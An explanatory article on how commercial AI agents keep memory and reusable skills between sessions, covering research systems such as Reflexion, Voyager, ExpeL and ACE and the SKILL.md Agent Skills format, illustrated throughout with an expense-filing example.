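# Persistent skills and procedural memory in commercial AI agents

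## What do memory and skills mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools to carry out tasks with several steps, such as reading files, searching the web, filling in forms and running code. Since 2024, companies that sell agents and assistants, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, have added stored notes and reusable instructions that persist between conversations. These change the text the model receives at the start of the next job or partway through it, but not the model itself. For example, a page of steps for closing the monthly accounts can change how an agent works next week without any retraining.

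Vendors usually call the notes "memory" and the packaged instructions "skills". Much of the public interest in AI memory concerns personal facts, such as a user's name, diet or tone of voice, but know-how matters more to whether an agent improves at a job with practice.

### Why an agent forgets

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer fixes the weights when training ends, and ordinary use does not change them. *From context to dreams* (2026), by the software company Red Hat, calls this stateless inference, in which the model receives a prompt, returns a response and retains nothing of the exchange. Everything particular to the job (the request, the files the agent has opened, the errors it has met) therefore has to be in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time.

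The software around the model, called the harness, fills that window. It passes the request to the model, runs the tools the model calls and puts the results back into the window, along with any instructions and stored notes. Designers build a harness to make up for what the model cannot do on its own, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that their assumptions become outdated as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness reset the context. No improvement in the models has so far stopped them from forgetting between jobs, because their weights are fixed.

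A session is one continuous run or conversation. When it ends, the context window empties, and "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic put it in a quote published by VentureBeat. The harness may keep a trace, also called a transcript, which records the request, the tool calls, the results and the answer. The trace affects later work only if the harness puts some of it in the model's context window or gives the model a way to look it up. A memory store consists of the files or database entries that a harness keeps between sessions for this purpose.

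Putting everything back into the context window doesn't work, because the window is too small and models use a full window less well than a nearly empty one. Anthropic's guidance for engineers describes a finite attention budget, in which models find information less precisely and reason less well across long stretches as the context grows. It recommends using the smallest set of useful text that will do the job. A person or process therefore has to choose what to keep.

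Without a good choice, an agent can waste a lot of work. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), describes a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new.

### Facts, events and procedures

Researchers classify the contents of a memory store using a scheme from the psychology of human memory. A 2023 framework called CoALA (Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents) applied the scheme to language models, and the framework has since become a default reference, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026). Semantic memory holds facts, episodic memory holds records of past events, and procedural memory holds knowledge of how to do something. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes them more plainly as what is known, what happened, and how to act.

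To see the difference, suppose an employee asks an agent to file the expenses for a trip in March. The agent opens the company's expense portal and uploads six receipts. Five go through, but the sixth, a 14-megabyte scan of a hotel bill, fails with the message "upload failed" and no reason. The agent tries again, then renames the file and tries a third time, before finding on the portal's help page that attachments are limited to 5 megabytes. It compresses the scan to 3 megabytes, checks that the date and total are still legible, and uploads it successfully. The session ends. In April the employee returns from another trip with another hotel scan that exceeds the limit.

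| Kind of content | What the agent could store in March | What it changes in April |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The expense portal accepts attachments of up to 5 MB. | The agent can foresee the rejection but has to work out a remedy. |
| Event | On 28 March the portal rejected a 14 MB hotel bill three times. A 3 MB copy went through. | The agent has a precedent, if it looks for one, and must draw the lesson itself. |
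| Procedure | Check the size of each receipt before uploading. If it exceeds 5 MB, compress it, make sure the date and total are legible, and upload the copy. | The agent follows the steps and the first upload succeeds. |

With nothing in the store, the agent repeats in April what it did in March, with three failed uploads and a search through the help page. Avoiding this saves a couple of minutes, but on a job that takes an agent most of a day, a similar detour could take hours.

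Changes also affect the entries differently. If the company raises the limit to 20 megabytes in May, the dated event stays true, but the fact becomes false and the procedure makes the agent shrink scans unnecessarily.

Real stores mix the three kinds of memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handles product returns. Each request leaves a record of an event. After hundreds of them, the agent might infer a rule, for example that customers whose goods arrived damaged within the past seven days qualify for express replacement. A stored script supplies the steps for processing a return. According to the paper, the hard part is deciding when a record of an event should become a general rule. In the expenses example, the help page confirms the rule. If the agent had only noticed that a smaller file went through, that one success would be weak evidence for a rule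 about size, since the earlier failure might have been due to a ten-minute portal outage. Human memory has no sharp boundary here either, and *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) treats the three-way division as a useful idealisation, with repetition gradually turning events into know-how.

Procedures have received the least explicit attention of the three. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for marketers, defines agent memory as storage for facts, preferences and past actions, which omits procedures. Red Hat's list of common memory types also omits them, though it acknowledges that other types exist. According to *Procedural Graphs* (2026), an agent's know-how mostly stays implicit in the model's weights or is scattered across prompt templates, skill libraries and workflow scripts.

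### Skills as packaged procedures

A skill gathers such know-how into one place. It is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it; in the Agent Skills format the instructions sit in a text file named SKILL.md. Jiang and colleagues give a formal definition, in which a skill has four parts:

*S* = (*C*, π, *T*, *R*)

*C* is the applicability condition. It takes the agent's observations and current goal, and returns 1 if the skill applies and 0 otherwise. π is the policy. It takes the observations and the history so far, and returns the next action or another skill to call. *T* is the termination condition, which determines when the skill has finished, successfully or not. *R* is the interface, which specifies the skill's name, inputs and outputs.

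For the expenses agent, *C* holds when the goal is to attach a receipt to a claim on this portal. The policy is to check, compress and then upload the file. *T* holds once the portal has accepted the file or the agent has found that no legible copy fits under the limit. *R* might be the name "upload-receipt", with a file as input and a confirmation number as output.

Jiang and colleagues justify each part of their definition by describing what fails without it. Without *C*, the agent cannot tell when to use the skill. Without *T*, whatever called the skill cannot tell when to carry on. Without *R*, nothing can call the skill, and without π, the skill is only a label. The definition also distinguishes skills from tools and plans. A command that compresses a file is a tool, because it performs a single operation with no judgement. A list of steps that an agent draws up for one trip is a plan,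 which is normally lost when the session ends.

The notation makes skills look more exact than most are. Jiang and colleagues allow the policy to be ordinary prose, so whether "use this for large receipts" covers a 4.9-megabyte file depends on the model's interpretation. A script that compares the file's size with a set limit avoids this ambiguity, which is one reason to include scripts in a skill.

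### Who wrote it

The procedure for large receipts could enter the store in three ways. Someone in the accounts department could type it in. After the upload went through, the employee could tell the agent to remember the procedure for next time. Or the agent could write it down unprompted.

In April the model receives the same words in all three cases, but the words do not deserve the same trust in each. *Agent memory*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, says that a convention that a software project's maintainers have approved has a different status from something an agent inferred while working. Storing the two together can give an observation more authority than it should have. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps them separate. People write their standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and Claude writes its own notes elsewhere.

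Leaving the agent to decide what to save also carries the opposite risk, that it saves nothing. Red Hat ran a small test with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps its memory in text files. In one session, the agent researched free weather services and recommended one for a hobby project called Beacon. When the testers asked it in the next session to pick up where it had left off, it replied that it had no record of the project. It had saved names and preferences during testing, but had not chosen to save anything about Beacon. With Mem0, an add-on that extracts memories after every turn without relying on the agent to do so, the agent went straight on to build the project in the second session.

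Red Hat's test shows that an agent with a working memory store can still start from nothing, because deciding to write to the store is a separate step that can fail. Red Hat concludes that the add-on removes this risk, but one task with one script is limited evidence for that, and an automatic extractor also has to choose what to keep.

Anthropic gives its newest models only light guidance on when to write a note to memory. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's work on memory, Anthropic tells Claude in a single instruction to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping, and leaves the rest to its judgement.

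### What does not count as memory

That account comes from Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). It defines memory as knowledge from experience that the agent saves in a readable form and keeps from one session to the next, according to 박정환's (2026) summary for Korean developers, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*. The definition excludes three things that people also call learning.

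Retraining is one way to carry what an agent learned in past sessions into later ones. A developer can adjust the model's weights with data from those sessions, which produces a different model. The new model doesn't store what it learned as lines of text, so nobody can open it and delete, for example, an entry about the company's expense portal.

Learning within a conversation is another. If the March trip had produced two oversized scans, the agent would probably have compressed the second without trying it first, because the first failure was still in its context window. This is a form of adaptation, but it lasts only until the session ends.

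Compaction is the easiest to confuse with memory, since it also involves writing something down. When a long session nearly fills the context window, the harness has the model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary so that it can finish the current job. The summary loses detail, so Anthropic's hosted agents also keep a full log outside the window. According to AI Engineer, the model can go back to that log for earlier context that the summary dropped. In practice, compaction and memory can be hard to separate. OpenClaw saves important context to its memory files just before it compacts a session, and whatever it saves there is memory because a later session can read it.

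Under Anthropic's definition, a skill that an accountant wrote would not be agent memory, because no agent learned it from experience. Jiang and colleagues count skills as procedural memory no matter who wrote them. Their broader definition is better for comparing products, because the harness delivers text written by people and text written by agents to the model in the same way, and an agent may later rewrite what a person started.

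### Four questions to ask of any product

Products that advertise "memory" can differ in almost everything that matters to the people who rely on them. Four questions bring the differences out:

1. Who decides to write something to the store?
2. Who approves it before it affects later work?
3. When does the harness load it?
4. Who can see it and delete it?

Approval matters most when many agents read from the same memory store. *O teu agente sonha*, a column in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, describes an imaginary agent that mistakes a one-off commercial exception for a rule and records it in shared memory. The next day, other agents apply it to every customer. The columnist advises asking who may write to which parts of memory, who approved a change and why, and how to restore the earlier version.

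A harness can insert stored text at the start of every session or leave it in a file for the agent to open. Inserted text reaches the model without any search, but it takes up room in every session, and any mistake in it reaches every session too. Text in a file takes up almost no room until the agent opens it, but it helps only if the agent does. Anthropic's file-based memory tool leaves text in files. As a safeguard, Claude checks its memory directory before starting a task and then opens the files it needs, according to Anthropic's documentation.

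Whether someone can see and delete an agent's memories depends on their role. A developer who uses Anthropic's hosted agents can read and edit each memory directly, and Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that every change leaves a permanent version. The log also shows which agent and session a memory came from, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. These features are for the developer, so the employee with the hotel bill sees the note about the portal only if the developer has built a screen that shows it.

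Self-directed accumulation occurs when an agent adds to its own lasting store of knowledge or skills without a person asking for that addition. An addition still counts as self-directed if a person has turned on a memory feature or given a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, because the agent picks the content. Consolidation also counts if a background process rereads old traces and rewrites the store between sessions without a request for the particular change. The agent's freedom then depends on whether its additions need approval. Some products include an approval step, in which a person must accept a new memory or skill before it affects later work, so the agent can only propose additions. Without that step, a rule the agent has saved, such as the one about large receipts, applies in April even if nobody has ever read it.

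## Where did the idea of agents learning from stored experience come from?

Researchers were modelling procedural memory long before language models existed. Jiang and colleagues point out that ACT-R and Soar, two computer models of human thinking, formalised it decades ago. ACT-R represents it as rules that pair a condition with an action. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, contributed the "option", a reusable course of action with one condition for starting and another for stopping. These correspond to *C* and *T* in Jiang and colleagues' definition of a skill.

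Language models made it possible to store a lesson as a sentence and have a program follow it later. Outside researchers also had a practical reason to try this, because the strongest models in 2023, such as GPT-4, ran only on their makers' servers, so researchers could change the input text but not the weights. Over the next three years, they built a series of agents that used the input text to carry experience from one attempt to the next.

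### Retrying with written self-criticism

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent retry a task after writing down what had gone wrong. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If it failed, a self-reflection model reads the trace and the score, then writes a short paragraph on the mistake and what to do instead. The harness adds that paragraph to the actor's context window, resets the environment and starts again. It keeps only the last one to three reflections to save room.

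One of the tasks was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both objects on the first desk, picked up the mug, walked to the second desk and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrongly attributed the failure to the order of its search, but it also recorded that the lamp was on the first desk. On the second attempt, it went straight to that desk and finished in three actions.

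The task comes from ALFWorld, a set of simulated households that an agent explores through text. Shinn and colleagues compared their agent with one that could also retry but wrote no reflections. Both used ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action. Over 12 rounds, the agent with reflections completed 130 of 134 tasks, 22 percentage points more than the agent without them. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, Reflexion solved 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

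Reflexion failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helping. Even where Reflexion works, it improves the agent only at the task it is retrying. For example, learning that the lamp is on desk 1 doesn't help the agent find a lamp in a different house.

### Saving the procedures that worked

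Two months after Reflexion, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) described an agent that built up a library of skills in the video game Minecraft. The game has no set goal, so GPT-4 chose each task itself, under a general instruction to discover as many different things as possible. It then wrote a program to carry out the task and ran it. If feedback from the game showed, for example, that the agent needed two more planks, GPT-4 revised the program. After each round, a second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. If it was, the harness saved the program under a name such as craftStoneShovel. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

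For each new task, Voyager's harness looked up the five most relevant programs in its library, and new programs could call old ones. Nobody asked for any particular skill, so Voyager is an early example of an agent accumulating skills on its own.

Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the rival agents. That difference reflects the whole system, including how it chooses tasks. The rivals were designed for text-based tasks and had no component for choosing suitable goals. When Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced Voyager's own choice of tasks with a random sequence, its item count fell by 93%.

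A smaller test better isolates the library's effect. The researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and asked for four items it had not made before, with three attempts at each. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but the library reduced the average for each item from between 26 and 36 rounds to between 18 and 21. The skills also helped a different agent, the popular open-source program AutoGPT, which failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

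*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to websites. When the agent finishes a task, a language model judges whether it succeeded. If so, the agent extracts the routines that other tasks might need and replaces specific details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes a slot for any product name. The harness adds these workflows to the agent's instructions for later tasks on the same site. Workflows can build on each other. After learning to find a place on a map by its name, the agent used those steps to begin a routine for finding a place's zip code.

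Wang, Mao and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites. It completed 35.5% of them, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent that worked without human help and 33.0% for one with 14 workflows written by human experts. WebArena generates many of its tasks from shared templates, which could inflate the score of an agent that stores routines, so they also tested it on a subset with only one task per template. There it scored 33.2%, against 20.5% for a comparable agent without workflows.

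The placeholders mattered less than one might expect. A simpler version that stored whole action sequences without generalising them scored 35.6%, though it took slightly more steps per task.

This agent reads its stored procedures as guidance, whereas Voyager runs its procedures as programs. The researchers also tried turning workflows into commands that the agent could call, but the agent used them in only 18.5% of tasks, and fixed sequences worked poorly on pages that change partway through. For example, a flight-booking site may respond to "New York" with a list of nearby airports, and a fixed sequence can't base its next step on that list.

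### Turning failures and successes into rules

Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory keep only successes in their libraries, while *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) also uses failures. Its agent first works through practice tasks, retrying each failed task up to three times with Reflexion, and saves every trace. The result is an early experience bank, a store of lessons or examples that an agent draws from its own past attempts.

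GPT-4 then compares the traces of a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, and looks for common patterns in groups of successes from different tasks. As it does this, it can add, edit, upvote or downvote rules in a list. A new rule starts with a count of two. An edit or an upvote raises the count by one, a downvote lowers it by one, and a rule is deleted when its count reaches zero. Zhao and colleagues added the count because even a successful attempt can be clumsy and suggest a bad rule.

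Suppose the agent has 20 steps to put a pan on the dining table. On its first attempt, it opens drawers and cabinets until it runs out of steps. It writes in a reflection that it should start with the cabinets it missed, but it runs out of steps again on the second attempt. On the third, it goes to the stove, finds the pan on a burner and finishes in time.

| What GPT-4 reads | Operation | Rule | Count |
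|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt beside the third | Add | Look for a pan on the stove before opening cabinets. | 2 |
| Second attempt beside the third | Edit | Look for an item first in the place where people use it. | 3 |
| Two attempts at another task, in which the soap was in a cabinet and not by the sink | Downvote | Unchanged | 2 |
| Eight successes from different tasks | Upvote | Unchanged | 3 |

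The attempts and votes here are invented, but the rule is close to one in ExpeL's list for ALFWorld, which is to consider an item's typical usage. For example, a pan is more likely to be on a stove burner or countertop than in a cabinet or drawer. In one test, the agent with this list found a pan at the first step, while plain ReAct searched drawers, countertops and cabinets and ran out of time.

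At test time, ExpeL gets one attempt at each unfamiliar task, with the full list of rules and a few successful traces from similar tasks in its context window. It succeeded on 59% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40% for ReAct. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, it succeeded on 39%, compared with 28% for ReAct. Reflexion reached 54% on ALFWorld and 40% on HotpotQA, but only after three retries of the same tasks.

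The agent scored 36% on HotpotQA with rules alone and 31% with examples alone, but on ALFWorld it did better with examples (55%) than with rules (50%). General advice seems to suit research questions, while household tasks depend on getting a particular sequence of actions right.

Zhao and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the agent's reflections when it wrote the HotpotQA rules. The success rate dropped from 39% to 29%, barely above ReAct's. They suspect that the reflections contained invented claims that made the rules misleading. An agent's explanation of a failure can evidently help it retry the task but still be a poor basis for a lasting rule.

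Later experience banks differ in what they keep. According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), Memp summarises traces as step-by-step procedures and revises them as evidence comes in. ReasoningBank keeps the reasoning and key decisions from each attempt, so it grows quickly and takes up a lot of the context window.

### Keeping a growing list intact

ExpeL's rules fitted in the context window, so the harness could include all of them every time. An agent that keeps working will eventually need to condense its list, and it can lose what it learned in the process. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report this happening with an earlier method that had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. After 60 tasks the notes ran to 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite the model condensed them to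 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes.

ACE stores lessons as short, separate entries in a list, and no model ever rewrites the whole list. A generator attempts the task and marks which stored entries helped or misled it. A reflector extracts lessons from the trace. A curator turns those lessons into new entries, and ordinary software merges them into the list and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which track how often it helped and how often it did harm. The counters serve a similar purpose to ExpeL's votes, except that they record what happened when the agent used an entry.

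Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email. ACE averaged 59.4%, compared with 42.4% for ReAct and 46.4% for GEPA, a leading method for improving an agent's instructions automatically. The same model played all three roles in ACE, so the gain didn't come from a stronger model teaching a weaker one.

ACE's notes are deliberately long. Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with detailed notes than with concise summaries, and can pick out what is relevant for themselves. Anthropic, by contrast, advises engineers to use the smallest set of useful text that will do the job. The disagreement may partly reflect different kinds of work. AppWorld tasks call for knowledge of many small quirks of particular applications, while Zhang and colleagues accept that question-answering tasks like those in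 HotpotQA often go better with short, general instructions. Long notes also cost less than their length suggests, because a provider can reuse its processing of text that stays the same between requests, which cut the bill for input text by 82.6% in their test.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) treats ACE's routine for managing notes as one of many possible routines, and has an agent evolve the routine as well as the notes. This method trained 13.6 times faster than ACE and needed about a fifth as many practice attempts to reach higher accuracy on the training tasks.

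### Skills that the agent rewrites

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* predicts that future systems will rewrite their own instructions using long-term records of their work. In *Memento-Skills*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a system in the format that commercial agents use. Each skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, prompts and scripts.

For each task, a router selects a skill for the agent to follow. A judge then marks the answer right or wrong, and a right answer raises the skill's recorded success rate. After a wrong answer, a language model reads the trace, identifies the skill most responsible and edits that skill's files, for instance by adding a check or an alternative approach. If a skill keeps failing, the system redesigns it or writes a new one. Before accepting an edit, the system generates a test case, runs the changed skill on it and restores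 the old version if the test fails.

The agent started with five basic skills, such as web search. It built up 41 while practising on GAIA, a benchmark of varied questions for AI assistants, and 235 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Zhou and colleagues then compared it on new questions with a version that went through the same cycle but never changed its skills. The agent scored 66.0% on GAIA, against 52.3% for the version with fixed skills, and 38.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 17.9%.

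The GAIA result is hard to interpret. The test had only 65 questions, so the gain amounts to about nine of them. Zhou and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that most of the skills improved during practice were never used in the test, because no test question was similar enough. Humanity's Last Exam, with 342 test questions grouped by subject, gives better evidence. There, the agent often reused a skill refined on one biology question for another. Jun Wang, a co-author, told VentureBeat that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are.

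### How did the agents know they had succeeded?

All of these systems need a success signal, some indication of whether an attempt worked. Without it an agent can't tell which traces to imitate and which to avoid. The signal in the experiments was often better than any an agent would have in real use.

Some of these agents learned from feedback that depended on knowing the correct answer. When Reflexion retried HotpotQA questions, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and told the agent whether they matched. The judge in Memento-Skills also received the reference answer, which helps explain why the agent's success rate on the GAIA practice questions rose from 65.1% on the first attempt to 91.6% after retries. Commercial agents would rarely get this feedback, because a customer who already had the answer would have little reason to ask for it. ExpeL used the benchmarks' scoring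 during practice but didn't need it during the test, which is closer to ordinary use.

Reflexion used simpler signals to judge attempts on other tasks. On ALFWorld, its most successful version treated an attempt as a failure if the agent repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. For programming, it wrote up to six tests and ran them. Only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Reflexion scored 77.1% on MBPP, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored without retries.

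The agent did worse with no tests than with imperfect ones. On 50 difficult problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full method solved 68%. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests, so that the agent could only reflect on its code, it solved 52%. They think the agent could no longer tell when a program was already correct, so it kept making harmful changes.

In Voyager and Agent Workflow Memory, another language model judged whether an attempt had succeeded. Removing Voyager's judge reduced the number of items it discovered by 73%. The judge once failed to recognise that spider string in the agent's possession meant it had beaten a spider. An error like that keeps a good skill out of the library. Accepting a failed attempt as a success is worse, because the agent then stores a faulty procedure. Wang, Mao and colleagues report that such workflows reduced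 their agent's performance.

ACE provides the most direct comparison, because Zhang and colleagues ran it with and without correct answers. On AppWorld, removing the answers lowered the score only from 59.4% to 57.2%, because the agent could still see whether its code ran. FiNER, a benchmark in which the model labels items in financial reports, offers no such feedback. When ACE updated its notes after each FiNER question, it scored 76.7% with the correct answers and 67.3% without them. The same model scored 70.7% with no notes, so the notes ACE wrote without correct answers made its score worse. However, on a second financial benchmark, which involves calculation, ACE gained 11 points without being given answers.

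These results suggest that the quality of feedback matters at least as much as how an agent takes notes. Agents that write code get fairly good feedback, because code either runs or produces an error, although code that runs can still do the wrong thing. An agent that drafts a contract or summarises a meeting gets no comparable check.

### What products took over

Commercial agents have adopted the parts of this research that are easy to add to an existing product. Claude Code and OpenClaw keep what they learn as text that people can read and correct, which Zhao and colleagues claimed as an advantage of ExpeL over retraining. Products also still use reflection after the fact, both in consolidation and in the memories that OpenAI's coding agent Codex draws from earlier sessions. Products have influenced research in turn, as the SKILL.md folders in Memento-Skills show.

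A dependable success signal is harder to supply. When the expenses agent uploads a compressed hotel bill, the portal's confirmation shows that the file was small enough, but not that someone in accounts could read the total. If the claim is returned three weeks later, the session is long over and the agent may never find out. An employee who says nothing might be satisfied or might have redone the work by hand. Jun Wang told VentureBeat that reliable self-improvement needs a well-designed system for judging performance, and that feedback should guide the agent's changes to itself.

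Most workplaces also repeat the same kind of task less often than benchmarks do. On WebArena's map tasks, Agent Workflow Memory made most of its progress within about the first 40 tasks. An employee who travels once a month would need more than three years to give an agent that many expense claims. Pooling experience across a company would be much faster, provided that the agent doesn't apply one person's exception to everyone.

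The research agents could also retry a task from the same starting point. Reflexion put the mug back on the desk between attempts. ExpeL used only environments in which the same action always has the same result, so any difference between two attempts had to come from the agent's actions. An agent at work can't unsend an email to see whether different wording would have been received better. It may have to write a rule from a single success, as with the hotel bill. SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, tests whether skills that agents write for themselves are useful.

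## How do Agent Skills work, and who writes them?

Voyager and Memento-Skills filled their own skill libraries as they worked, but commercial skills began as instructions that people wrote for agents. On 16 October 2025, Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, a format in which each skill is a folder of files on the computer where the agent runs. Anthropic had already been using the format quietly. Simon Willison (2025), in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*, found that the document-creation features Claude gained in September consisted entirely of skills.

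Because skills are files, they work only in a harness that lets the model read files and run commands. Willison, a software developer, considers this requirement the biggest difference from earlier add-ons such as ChatGPT plugins.

### What goes in the folder

The only file a skill must contain is SKILL.md, which has a header of labelled fields followed by instructions in ordinary text. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires two header fields, a name and a description. The name can have up to 64 characters and must match the name of the folder. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should say what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields cover the licence, the software the skill needs, details such as author and version, and any tools the agent may use without asking permission.

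A skill for the oversized hotel bill might look like this:

```
---
name: upload-receipt
description: Attaches receipts to claims on the company expense
  portal. Use when the user files expenses or a receipt fails to
  upload. Do not use for supplier invoices.
---

1. Run scripts/size.py on the receipt to get its size in MB.
2. If it is over 5 MB, compress a copy to under 5 MB.
3. Check that the date and total are legible in the copy.
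4. Upload the file. Stop when the portal shows a confirmation number.
5. If no legible copy fits under 5 MB, stop and ask the user.

For receipts in a foreign currency, read references/currencies.md.
```

The format suggests three subfolders: "scripts" for code, "references" for background documents, and "assets" for templates, images and data files. In this example, the script measures the file, and the model doesn't read the currency notes for domestic trips. One of Anthropic's example skills, for making animated images for the messaging service Slack, also includes a function that checks whether an image is under Slack's 2-megabyte limit. If it isn't, the model can try again.

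The format requires less than Jiang and colleagues' four-part definition of a skill. The name and description cover the applicability condition and part of the interface, and the numbered steps supply the policy. The format doesn't require a termination condition like the ones in steps 4 and 5. Software can reject a skill that has no description, but it can't easily detect one that would make the agent compress the same scan repeatedly without stopping.

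*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding some of the missing information to the header, including the limits of a skill's use, its expected cost and a simpler fallback. It also examined 767,430 public skills and found that about 60% consist of only a SKILL.md file and that the median SKILL.md is about 1,200 tokens long.

### Loading in stages

An agent with many skills can't keep all of them in its context window, so the harness first loads only each skill's name and description, then loads the rest of a skill when the agent needs it. This is called progressive disclosure. For the expenses agent, it happens in three stages.

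1. When the session starts, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill in the context window.
2. The employee asks the agent to file the expenses for the April trip. The model sees that the request fits the description of upload-receipt and opens its SKILL.md with an ordinary file-reading command.
3. The model follows the instructions and runs the script. Only the script's output, such as "14.2", enters the context window, and the code does not. If the trip was domestic, the model never opens the currency notes.

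Anthropic's developer documentation page *Agent Skills* puts a skill's name and description at about 100 tokens and its instructions at fewer than 5,000. With fifty skills installed, the names and descriptions loaded at the start use about 5,000 tokens. Opening one skill adds fewer than 5,000 more, for a total of about 10,000 at most. Loading all fifty in full at the start would use up to about 255,000 tokens (50 × 5,100), roughly 25 times as much, even without any reference files.

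That ratio applies to skills that are as long as the documentation allows. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives much smaller typical sizes, about 50 tokens for the name and description and 500 for a whole SKILL.md file. Using those figures or the median from public collections, the ratio is closer to eight or ten to one.

| Sizes used for the fifty skills | At the start | After opening one | All fifty in full |
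|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation: 100 tokens, then up to 5,000 | 5,000 | up to 10,000 | up to 255,000 |
| Median public skill: 100 tokens, 1,200 for the whole file | 5,000 | 6,200 | 60,000 |
| Anthropic's 2026 article: 50 tokens, 500 for the whole file | 2,500 | 3,000 | 25,000 |

Even short descriptions add up in a large collection, so products limit the length of the list. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's default limit is 1% of the context window, so fifty entries of 100 tokens each would fit only in a window of at least 500,000 tokens. When the list is too long, Claude Code keeps every name but drops descriptions, starting with the skills that people and the model use least. An expenses skill that runs once a month would be among the first to lose its description, which would make the model even less likely to choose it. Codex's limit is about 2%, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*.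 Codex shortens descriptions first, then leaves out some skills and displays a warning if the list is still too long.

Once Claude Code has loaded a skill's instructions, they stay in the context window for the rest of the session unless Claude Code compacts the conversation. After compaction, it restores the first 5,000 tokens of each skill, beginning with the most recent, until it reaches a total of 25,000 tokens. Anthropic therefore advises authors to put the most important instructions near the top.

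### How the model chooses a skill

The model itself picks a skill by comparing the request with the skill descriptions in its context window, so a vague description can make a good skill useless. The Agent Skills specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as a poor example. It recommends listing the skill's operations, such as extracting text and filling in forms, along with words a user is likely to mention.

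Descriptions also need to cover when not to use a skill. *Shell + Skills + Compaction* (Guo, 2026) reports that switching to skills initially reduced triggering by about 20% in targeted tests at Glean, an early customer for OpenAI's version of skills. Triggering recovered after Glean added edge cases and examples of when not to use each skill. The upload-receipt skill includes a line about supplier invoices for the same reason, since an invoice looks much like a receipt but probably goes through a different system.

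Users can choose a skill themselves by typing a slash and its name in Claude Code or a dollar sign and its name in Codex. A skill's author can also prevent the model from choosing it. Anthropic recommends this for actions with consequences, such as releasing a new version of a product, where a person should decide the timing.

In Li and colleagues' tests, agents usually opened the skills they needed, and most of the remaining failures came after that step. But each task came with skills that experts had selected for it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that agents in ordinary use have to choose from whatever skills are installed, and often carry memories from earlier work. Choosing among fifty skills of uneven quality is probably harder than noticing two or three picked for the task.

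### Standing instructions, tools and documents

Before skills, developers already had several ways to tell an agent how to work, and all of them remain in use.

| | When the model sees it | Example for the expenses agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) | In full, from the start of every session | Ask the employee before submitting any claim. |
| Tool | A short description first, then the result of each call | A command that compresses a file |
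| Retrieved document | When a search finds it | The portal's help page about attachments |
| Skill | Name and description first, then the instructions if the model opens them | The five steps in upload-receipt |

Codex and some other coding agents read standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md, while Claude Code reads them from CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's *Customization* advises keeping AGENTS.md small and using it for rules that Codex should follow every time. Anthropic similarly suggests moving a section of CLAUDE.md into a skill once that section "has grown into a procedure rather than a fact". Claude Code has a command that looks for such sections and offers to move them.

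Skills work alongside tools. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. OpenAI's *Build skills* recommends using an MCP connection for live data and access rights, and a skill for the order of the steps and the decisions between them. The two also differ in how many tokens they use. In 2025, Willison noted that GitHub's official MCP connection alone used tens of thousands, whereas a skill used only a few dozen until the model opened it.

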